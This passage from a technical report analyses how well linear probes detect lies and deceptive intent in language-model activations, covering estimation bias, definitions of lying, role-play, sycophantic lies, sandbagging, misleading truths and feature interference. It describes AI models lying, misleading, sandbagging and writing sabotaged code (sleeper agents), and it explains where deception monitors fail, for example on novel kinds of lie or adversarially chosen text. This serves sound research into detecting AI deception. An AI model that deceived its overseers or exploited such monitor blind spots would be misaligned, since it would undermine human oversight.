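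A Fisher discriminant ratio divides the variance between class averages by the variance within classes. For scores along one direction and equally common classes, the ratio equals d′²/4, so it predicts detection exactly as well as d′ does. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports a Fisher ratio for every layer of five models. One version of each model was fine-tuned on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, and the task was to tell the two versions' activations apart. The ratio ranged from 3.2 in a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B to 767 in the last layer of Gemma-2-9B. AUROC reached its maximum of 1.000 within the first three layers of four of the models, so it could not reflect most of these differences. Zolfaghari also uses a "directional signal-to-noise ratio", in which the noise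 is random noise injected into the activations, not natural variation between texts. This ratio relates to how well a probe withstands the injected noise.

J-Lens loudness has no noise term. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) define it in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* as the logarithm of the total probability that the Jacobian lens assigns to a set of words related to a property, such as "left" and "up" for direction of movement. The lens is a method that translates an activation into the words the model is disposed to produce. Measuring loudness requires no labels or trained probe. They tested it on the reasoning of two models navigating grid mazes, with probes that predicted which of four possible moves came next. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on the loudest tokens was 80% accurate on such tokens and 61% accurate on random ones, where guessing would give 25%. When they used the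 lens itself to predict the move, it was only 27% accurate at the loudest layer.

So loudness indicates where a model is processing a subject, which helps with choosing tokens, but it doesn't measure how far apart the alternatives are. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe two layers after the loudest layer was also about two percentage points more accurate than one at the loudest layer.

### Estimating separation from few samples

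In practice, Δ and Σ are estimated from samples, and the errors can be large. Hai and Li simulated activations with 768 dimensions and a true separation of 0, and drew 300 samples. The naive estimate of d′, which takes Δ and Σ from the same samples and puts them into the formula, was 3.24. A detector with that d′ would have an AUROC of 0.989, but the true AUROC was 0.5, which is chance.

Most of this error comes from squaring. Even if two classes have the same true average, their sample averages differ a little in every dimension. The formula for s² adds up the squares of these differences, and because squares are never negative, they cannot cancel out. If the 300 samples were evenly divided and Σ were known exactly, the squares would add up to about 768 × (1/150 + 1/150) = 10.24. The square root is 3.2, close to Hai and Li's estimate.

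Inverting the covariance matrix causes a separate problem. Around their two class averages, 300 samples can vary in at most 298 directions. The remaining 470 directions have a sample variance of exactly zero, and dividing by it would make s infinite. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance with a matrix that has equal variance in all directions:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)·(sample covariance) + λ·(average variance)·I,

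where I is the identity matrix. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which whitens a model's scores on a set of persona directions, sets λ to 0.05. If the average variance is 1, a direction with a sample variance of 0 then counts as having 0.05, and one with a sample variance of 10 counts as having 9.55. Hai and Li use the Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses λ from the data.

When λ is 1, Σ_λ⁻¹Δ points along the plain mean difference, so shrinkage covers the range between that and Fisher's direction. Which direction works better depends on the number of samples. As *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) recounts, Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that the error rate of Fisher's rule approaches 50% as the number of dimensions outgrows the number of samples. Ignoring correlations works better in that situation,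 according to Fan and colleagues, although errors in the class averages alone can still make a classifier no better than guessing. A mean-difference probe may thus beat a Fisher probe in a small experiment even if its direction is much worse in principle.

Shrinkage makes the inverse usable but does not remove the inflation from squaring. Cross-fitting does. Hai and Li

1. split the samples at random into halves A and B;
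2. estimate Δ separately in each half, and a shrunken Σ in half A;
3. compute Δ_AᵀΣ_A⁻¹Δ_B in place of the squared form;
4. average the result over four random splits and take the square root.

The sampling errors in Δ_A and Δ_B are independent, so their products average to zero. In the simulation with no true separation, the cross-fitted estimate was 0.50, probably not closer to 0 because a square root cannot be negative. In other simulations with many dimensions per sample, the typical error was 8% with cross-fitting and 75% without.

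A formula can also correct for both problems, provided there are enough samples. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, derive one for neural recordings. For two classes with T cases each and N dimensions, it is equivalent to

corrected s² = (naive s²)·(2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/T.

The multiplication corrects for inverting a noisy covariance matrix, and the subtraction corrects for squaring. With 100 dimensions and 200 cases per class, for example, a naive s of 3.16 becomes 2.54. The formula requires T to exceed (N + 2)/2. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, that means more than 2,049 cases per class, which few deception datasets have.

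A probe trained on limited data does not find the best direction, so its d′ on held-out data tends to understate the separation and gives an estimate of s that is too low. In simulations with 50 neurons, Kanitscheider and colleagues needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons before a trained decoder recovered 90% of the true information. With 250 trials per condition, the corrected formula was typically within 11% of the true value and the decoder within 24%. An uncorrected estimate from the training data overstates the separation.

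Ying and colleagues report values of s from 22 to 2,725, but the true separations are probably much smaller. They calculated s on the same half of the data that they used to train the probes, and they describe no correction for bias. One of their deception datasets had only 371 samples, far fewer than the number of dimensions in the activations. Their AUROC results are more reliable because they came from the other half of the data.

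### What the separation belongs to

Like a probe's performance, s depends on which activations are used as well as on the model. Both Δ and Σ change from layer to layer. In Zolfaghari's models, the Fisher ratio generally grew with depth, long after AUROC had stopped improving. The results on loud and random tokens show that the choice of tokens matters too.

The choice of texts can matter just as much. Hai and Li measured how well three models' activations separated pairs of demographic groups, first in sentences built from templates and then in paraphrases written by another language model. With the model, layer and attribute held fixed, the separation fell in all twelve comparisons, to between 24% and 57% of its original value. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8, while AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.984. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the normal model predicts a hit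 rate of almost 100% for the templates and about 69% for the paraphrases. Part of the drop in separation may be due to the smaller number of paraphrases, since fewer samples lead to more shrinkage, which lowers the estimate. But paraphrases also vary in ways that templates do not, which increases Σ.

The separation therefore depends on the model, the layer and the input distribution of each class. The d′ of an existing probe also depends on the probe's direction, w. Calculating it for new texts means keeping the old w and using the new Δ and Σ in the ratio. The result cannot exceed the new s and may be far below it.

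In an extreme case, Zolfaghari's probes separated the honest and dishonest versions almost perfectly on the original questions, but their AUROC on paraphrased questions was between 0.52 and 0.59. The paraphrases could still have had a large s, because the old direction may have been far from the best one for them. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a d′ of 0.18. If a new probe could reach a d′ of 3 on the paraphrases, the old direction would have to be about 87 degrees from the best one after whitening. Testing this would require enough labelled paraphrases to estimate s.

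## Whether honesty and intent are single quantities

Split any collection of texts into two groups and their average activations will differ at least slightly, so it is always possible to compute a separation s. It measures honesty only if four premises hold:

1. Lying is defined well enough for someone to label the cases.
2. The model represents whether it is lying.
3. The representation is linear, so that lying shifts the average activation.
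4. The shift has the same direction in every context.

If the first premise fails, we cannot say what Δ measures. If the second fails, Δ reflects some other difference between the groups. A purely nonlinear representation could leave Δ at zero, even if a more complex probe could read the representation. If the fourth premise fails, Δ averages several different shifts, so it changes with the mix of lies in the data.

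### Which cases count as lies

People use "lie" and "deception" for several things that can come apart.

| Case | Statement is false | Model believes it is false | Aim is to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Lie told to deceive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong answer followed by a confession | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes |
| Line spoken in role-play | Often | Disputed | Probably not |

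Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. A stick insect, which misleads predators with its body, and an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, are not being strategic. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum, and Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about Anthropic's sleeper agents.

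Telling a reflex from a plan takes experiments. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. The equivalent test for a language model would be to change the model's estimate of what its listener believes and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

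Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, adding stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told the model to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

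A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, its false answers were honest.

The working definition here, a knowing falsehood, does not depend on the model's aims. A reflexive lie and a planned one both count, as long as the model believes the statement is false. The definition also covers a case that Smith and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B. A user said that the right answer to a question about viruses would help to build a bioweapon, and that the model must reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a deceiver would be unlikely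 to reveal. Smith and colleagues discuss knowing falsehood as a target and expect it to be much easier to elicit than strategic deception. But they point out that it still depends on belief, so the problems of role-play and changed beliefs remain.

One solution is to specify whose belief counts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. On this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even if the character believes it. The practical reason for this definition is that a reader is misinformed either way.

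This is a stipulation, but different labellers who follow it should reach the same answer. One drawback is that Gemini's claim to be Qwen would count as a lie even if the prompt had changed what Gemini believed. The procedure also works only for questions to which the model has a stable answer. Evidence of belief is often missing in practice. *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors, found that most existing models trained to lie did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said.

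### Whether the model represents falsehood

Even with perfect labels, a probe may detect something other than belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe for Meta's LLaMA 30B. Depending on the layer, the probe classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes, adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

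These failures show that a probe's high accuracy on one set of statements is weak evidence about what the probe detects. The model may still have had the information, since Laubrock's probes for negated statements succeeded where probes trained without negation failed.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more data can only partly solve the problem of getting a probe to track truth. Researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe could track any of these properties instead. Separating truth from all of them would require disputed statements, which nobody can label reliably.

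A method called contrast-consistent search avoids labels altogether. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. But truth is not the only property that passes this test. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1,

so "true and commonly believed" would do just as well. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, most of the probes simply learned which sentences contained a negation, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

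A model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't believe. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. Reversing the uncle's predictions gives excellent forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate predictions from a model's activations even if the model never uses the activations that way.

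In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling a representation a belief. It should be

- accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer;
- coherent across negations, combinations and rephrasings of statements;
- uniform, so that the same decoding method works for every subject;
- in use, meaning that it helps to determine what the model writes.

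Each is a matter of degree. The extreme form of uniformity is the fourth premise above, that one direction represents truth for every sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between that and having no consistent direction. They add that better methods might recover a useful kind of uniformity even if truth appears at different layers for different sentences.

There is more reason to expect a model to represent truth than deceit, because truth is useful for predicting many kinds of text. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A program that searches through possible moves may often play such attacks without having any internal feature for them, because the search finds each one separately. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no common cause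 inside it.

Role-play directly tests whether honesty is a single quantity. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models, which answered both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as astrologers and medieval physicians. In the raw data, the false answers can be identified from the prompt alone, so the researchers also placed true and false answers under the same character's prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially in this second version.

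Some of those probes were tracking obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a model "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. Two other tests separated truth from likelihood and from a character's beliefs. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests. But a new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and separated true from false answers best in the role-play data. So a model's default belief seems to remain readable while it plays a character who disagrees, at least for simple facts.

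### What it means to find a hundred directions

The third premise, linearity, has good support within individual datasets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. For nine of the ten, a probe trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993.

A property that linear probes can detect may still occupy many dimensions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near chance for the smallest models (1.5 billion parameters) and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They then used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction from the activations.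 It took about 20 rounds to remove all the linearly readable information from a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for two larger ones.

The procedure can find more than one direction even when lying causes only one shift, so its results don't show that the larger models have a hundred separate signals of deception. In the two-number example from the previous section, Δ is (2, −1) and the best direction is (3, −4), with a d′ of 3.16. Removing (3, −4) leaves only the direction (4, 3). Along that direction, the mean score shifts by 5 with a variance of 65, so d′ is still 0.62 and the procedure finds a second direction. If we remove Δ instead, d′ drops to zero in a single round. With thousands of correlated dimensions, one shift could keep the procedure going for many rounds.

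Boxo and colleagues also warn that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not produce true deception. Their result shows that the information is spread widely over the activations. We have to compare Δ between different kinds of lie to find out whether there are several signals.

### One direction or many

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe trained on one type of statement works on others. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, and on some, but not all, existing tests of deception.

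Probes trained on the other types, however, did barely better than chance on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For the first, sycophantic lies, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer, and looked for cases where the model switched to agree. For the second, which they call expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on sycophantic lies detected them with an AUROC above 0.95. Under the equal-variance model, these results imply that the ordinary truth direction is at least 85 degrees from the best direction for sycophantic lies, after whitening.

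Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions are more general than others, and that a probe trained on one type of lie usually finds a mix of these directions. They then removed the directions that worked for every type and trained new probes on each type. These probes were accurate on their own type but close to chance on the others, which a single shared Δ could not explain.

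The expectation-inverted dataset partly raises a question of definition, because it counts true statements as lies when the user expected false ones. Under the working definition they are not lies, so a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would get an AUROC of 0 on this dataset. A probe that succeeds on both this dataset and ordinary statements must score the same true sentence as honest in one context and dishonest in the other, so it isn't detecting literal truth. It may be detecting whether a statement fits what the context calls for, which is close to the obedience that misled the probes in von Klinski's tests.

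Sycophantic lies are harder to dismiss, because the model had given a different answer when there was no one to please. Part of the gap seems to come from post-training. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions.

It is also doubtful that models use the general direction. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to factual questions over wrong ones. Most of the directions specific to one type of statement strengthened the preference slightly, while the general direction weakened it. The effects were small, and using only factual questions favoured the directions derived from factual data. Still, the general direction may be good for detecting falsehood even if the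 model doesn't rely on it.

Probes for the intention to deceive vary even more. Natarajan and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of texts in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest in one and an instruction to be dishonest in the other. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. Δ is therefore the shift caused by the instruction, and the training data need not contain any lies.

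Natarajan and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens across 2,000 probes. The wording explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content. The result also means that the deception direction a researcher finds depends mostly on how they phrase the contrast.

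Researchers wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffs, hoaxes and white lies. The standard instruction gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they picked each winner on the data used to score it. Still, the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

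The scores of the probes for sixteen types of deception fell into a few clusters, so the probes don't detect sixteen separate signals. One cluster contained evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms. The probes' names also don't reliably match what they detect. On artificial data for each type, the matching probe was among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases.

Poor transfer can also happen when a shared signal exists but the probe misses it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, including false reports about insider trading and sandbagging. They reduced the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play data varied most. They then used labelled examples from the new dataset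 to search for the components that helped a probe transfer, but not to set the probe's weights.

| Probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

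Between 8 and 15 components were enough, on average. The ordinary probe had put most of its weight on components that did not transfer. For the second row, a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring texts for each component and judged, without seeing the new data, whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. These judgments helped a lot with insider trading and only a little with sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one source of training data, but their results suggest that role-play and these other deceptions share more than direct transfer shows.

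### Misleading truths

A perfect detector of knowing falsehoods could still miss a deceiver who says nothing false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American perjury case *Bronston v. United States*. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had personal accounts.

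Some models can also deceive without lying when asked to. Berger gave three small models this instruction and had them choose between an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth for each question. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth for 74 of 97 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 67 and Mistral 7B for only 22.

Berger then trained truth probes on true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers in a short dialogue, and tested the probes on honest answers, lies and misleading truths. He reports how often each probe flagged each kind of answer, so we can convert his results to d′.

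| Model | Probe's training data | d′, lies | d′, misleading truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single statements | 1.72 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single statements | 1.91 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 2.48 | 1.98 |
| Mistral 7B | Single statements | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 1.28 | 1.83 |

When the probes read single statements without the question, d′ for misleading truths is about half that for lies. Even this smaller signal can't come from deception, because "Most african predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras" is a true sentence that misleads only as an answer to someone who asked what hippos eat. The probes were probably reacting to the style or content of the handwritten sentences.

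The gap shrinks in dialogues, and for Mistral it reverses. Berger suggests that these probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness, but they could also be detecting answers that don't properly address the question, which would include many harmless ones. He proposes looking instead for the model's representation of what its listener believes, since all deception causes a false belief.

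Berger presents his results as an objection to Smith and colleagues, who write that detecting knowing falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. But they have in mind a detector that relies on follow-up questions after each task. Bronston would have had to admit his personal accounts, lie or dodge again if the examiner had asked him about them directly.

### A ratio for each kind of lie

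If different kinds of lie cause different shifts, each kind has its own Δ and within-class covariance, and therefore its own separation s. A detector that uses one direction for all lies has a different d′ for each kind, and the smallest d′ is its worst case. Pooling all lies can hide that worst case. For example, a detector with a d′ of 4 on 90% of lies and 0 on the other 10% has an overall AUROC of 0.948.

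How much detectability a single direction loses depends on the angles between the shifts for different kinds of lie. Suppose there are K kinds, each with a d′ of 4 along its own best direction. Suppose also that they share the same noise and honest average, and that their whitened shifts are at right angles. The single direction that maximizes the lowest d′ across the kinds is the sum of the whitened shifts, which gives a d′ of 4/√K for every kind. One can instead train a probe for each kind and raise an alarm if any probe exceeds its threshold. Limiting each probe's false-alarm rate to 1%/K then keeps the total within 1%.

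| Kinds of lie, K | d′, best single direction | Hit rate, single direction | Hit rate, one probe per kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 69% | 92% |
| 5 | 1.79 | 30% | 87% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 9% | 78% |

Stricter thresholds reduce detection much less than a compromise direction does. If we know only that a lie shifts the activations in some direction within a five-dimensional subspace, we can whiten the activations, project them onto five perpendicular directions in that subspace, and sum the squared scores. This catches 73% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, whichever way the shift points.

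The same formula shows that one probe can fit every dataset even if there is no single signal. If five perpendicular shifts each had a d′ of 8, a probe along their sum would have a d′ of 3.6 and an AUROC of 0.994 on each of them. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones.

All of this assumes that we have examples of every kind of lie. If a new kind produced a shift at right angles to all the known ones, a detector would flag it no more often than it flags honest answers, and no calculation from the existing data would reveal it. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible, but caution that coverage is never guaranteed.

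Intent, too, needs a separate s for each behaviour. For the sleeper agents, a tester can label each prompt by whether the model goes on to write flawed code, so s is well defined whether the sabotage is a plan or a reflex. An s for the intent to deceive in general would need labels for the model's aims. We usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. Smith and colleagues point out that with a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

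## What counts as noise and what is a confound

Every separation s compares a shift with noise, which this report has so far treated only as a covariance matrix. Neuroscientists can measure noise by showing an animal the same thing repeatedly. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, describes a neuron in a cat's visual cortex whose firing rate varied widely between showings of the same drifting striped pattern, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean.

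In principle, a language model's activations don't vary when the same text is repeated, because the forward pass, which turns an input into activations, is a fixed series of calculations. If noise meant only variation between repeats, any difference between a lie and an honest answer would have an infinite d′. The noise that limits a probe must therefore come mostly from sources other than variation between repeats.

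### Repeating the same input

Psychologists separate an observer's internal noise from variation in the stimuli by presenting the same stimuli twice. Any inconsistency between the two sets of responses must be internal, as *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* points out. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* models the observer's evidence as the sum of a part that depends only on the stimulus and internal noise that changes with each presentation.

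A language model's internal noise is tiny but not zero. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests in batches, and the rounding for one request can depend on which others share its batch.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared how sentiment and spam probes classified the same texts across runs that differed only in batch size, number format and, in some cases, hardware. It used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the probes read activations from the end of the prompt, 0.076% of classifications changed between runs. None of 201,960 classifications changed when the models ran in a 32-bit format and only the batch size varied.

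Rounding matters more once the model starts generating text. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by the twentieth token the two runs had diverged for 25%. Across all the changes Khatri tested, 12.9% of verdicts at the twentieth token flipped when the generated texts had diverged, compared with 0.15% when they had not.

Carandini found that the voltage inside a neuron varied little between trials, but because a neuron fires only when its voltage crosses a threshold, small fluctuations near the threshold became large differences in firing rate. A model that always picks the most probable token also has a sharp cut-off. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can decide between them, and the rest of the output may differ.

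Even so, the flips were about equally common in both directions, and AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they have to work at low false-alarm rates on harder cases.

### Variation between texts

Most nuisance variance in a probe's score comes from differences between inputs, such as their topic, length, style and persona. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) measured how far the activations of Qwen2.5-7B moved when texts changed style but kept their meaning. The squared shift along a set of random directions was 522 for rewriting the text in the passive voice, 465 for making it wordier and 194 for turning it into a question. Prompt format also matters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that only 27.3% of the variance in a probe's direction was common to all the wordings placed around a task.

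A single dimension can account for much of the variance. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a model whose variance in one dimension was so extreme that the difference between two contrasting personas collapsed or reversed over ranges of layers. The remedy was to divide each dimension's mean difference by its variance, which is Fisher's correction without the correlations between dimensions.

Sampling is another source of noise, since the same question can lead to different answers with different activations. If a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 between prompts and 0.6 between answers to the same prompt, the total variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Fixing the random seed makes an answer repeatable, but a different seed would still give a different score.

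Whether variation in a probe's score between sampled answers to the same prompt counts as noise depends on the property the probe detects. For a probe that detects tests, this variation is noise, because the model's answer doesn't change whether the prompt is a test. But a model may lie in one answer and tell the truth in the next, and a lie detector's score should differ between the two.

### Interference between features

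Variation between texts can also be described in terms of features. Suppose a model represents each feature, such as "this is in French" or "this mentions a dog", along its own direction. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can all be at right angles to each other. If the model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, some of the directions must overlap, and a probe for one feature also responds to others.

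To find the size of this interference, let a₁, a₂, … be the feature directions, each of length 1, and let zⱼ be the strength of feature j in a given text. The activation is the sum of all zⱼaⱼ. Projecting it onto aᵢ gives

score = zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j.

1. Choose coordinates so that aᵢ points along the first axis. Then aᵢ · aⱼ is simply the first coordinate of aⱼ.
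2. The squares of the d coordinates of aⱼ add up to 1. If its direction is random, each square averages 1/d, so the overlap has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d.
3. If k other features are active with strength 1 and their directions are independent, their variances add up to k/d.

The interference therefore has a standard deviation of √(k/d). Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state the same result in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* and derive the exact distribution for random directions.

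If there are many more features than dimensions, arranging their directions carefully can reduce the average squared overlap only slightly compared with random directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that for m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least m(m − d)/d. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least about 0.9/d, compared with 1/d for random directions.

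For any one text, the interference is deterministic, because training has fixed the directions and the same active features always change the score by the same amount. It acts as noise across texts because different texts activate different features. Topic and style are presumably features too, so we should not add interference to the nuisance variance as if it were a separate source.

Suppose a property has strength c when present and 0 when absent, and k other features are active either way. Then d′ = c√(d/k), where d is the number of dimensions. The next table uses d = 4,096 and assumes values for k, because nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model.

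| Other active features, k | Interference | d′, strength 1 | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | d′, strength 0.5 | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 6.4 | over 99.9% | 3.2 | 81% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 81% | 1.6 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 38% | 1.0 | 9% |

Interference is a minor problem for a strong feature with 100 others active and a serious one for a weak feature among 400. It is also worse for a property that has no feature of its own. A model might represent "I am asserting this" and "this is false" but have no feature for lying. A probe could add the two directions, and its score would rise by 1 when the second feature became active alongside the first. But the interference would be about √(2k/d), by Li and colleagues' formula for pairs. With k = 400, d′ would be 2.3 instead of 3.2, and the hit rate would be 47% instead of 81%.

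These are averages over typical texts, and the worst case is much harder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that about k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read all m features accurately, whichever k of them are active, and that nearly that many are necessary. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about k log m dimensions are enough if the probes only have to succeed with high probability for a given set of active features.

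Suppose there are a million features, 26 are active, and every probe's error must stay below 0.5. If a 1% chance of failure is acceptable, Vompa's formula requires about 4,000 dimensions. The construction by Garg and colleagues, which has to work for every combination of 26 features, requires about 174,000.

Typical interference is much smaller than the worst case because overlaps of opposite sign usually cancel. In 4,096 dimensions, a random overlap has an average size of 0.0125. If 100 active features all pushed the score upwards, they would raise it by about 1.25, which is more than the property itself contributes and eight times the typical interference. So √(k/d) is the right measure for average performance on ordinary text. The worst case matters if someone can choose the text to fool the probe, or if even rare false alarms are a serious problem.

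Interference limits linear probes more than it limits the information in the activations. Methods that estimate all the active features together can work with a number of dimensions proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. Garg and colleagues also show that just adding an activation function to a linear probe does not help much.

Real feature directions are not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. A text about December would then raise the "Christmas" score every time, instead of raising and lowering it equally often. If a feature that often accompanies lies had a direction close to that of lying, its interference would make lies look easier to detect than they are.

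### The same probe with different negatives

The noise comes from the texts, so it depends on which texts we choose. The invented example below uses the same probe and the same set of lies throughout, and the lies' scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Only the honest answers change from row to row. In the third row, the d′ column gives dₐ instead because the two spreads differ.

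| Honest answers | Mean | Standard deviation | d′ | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather reports | −2 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |
| Answers to trivia questions | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.983 | 75% |
| Ordinary traffic on many subjects | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.910 | 5% |
| Truthful accounts of other people's lies | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.856 | 20% |

The probe catches between 5% and 99.6% of the same lies, depending on which negatives they are compared with. d′ is lower with ordinary traffic than with trivia answers because the probe's scores vary more on ordinary traffic. Scores on accounts of other people's lies vary no more than those on trivia answers, but d′ is still lower because their average is closer to that of the lies. A threshold fixed in advance to give 1% false alarms on trivia questions would give 12% on ordinary traffic and 20% on accounts of lies.

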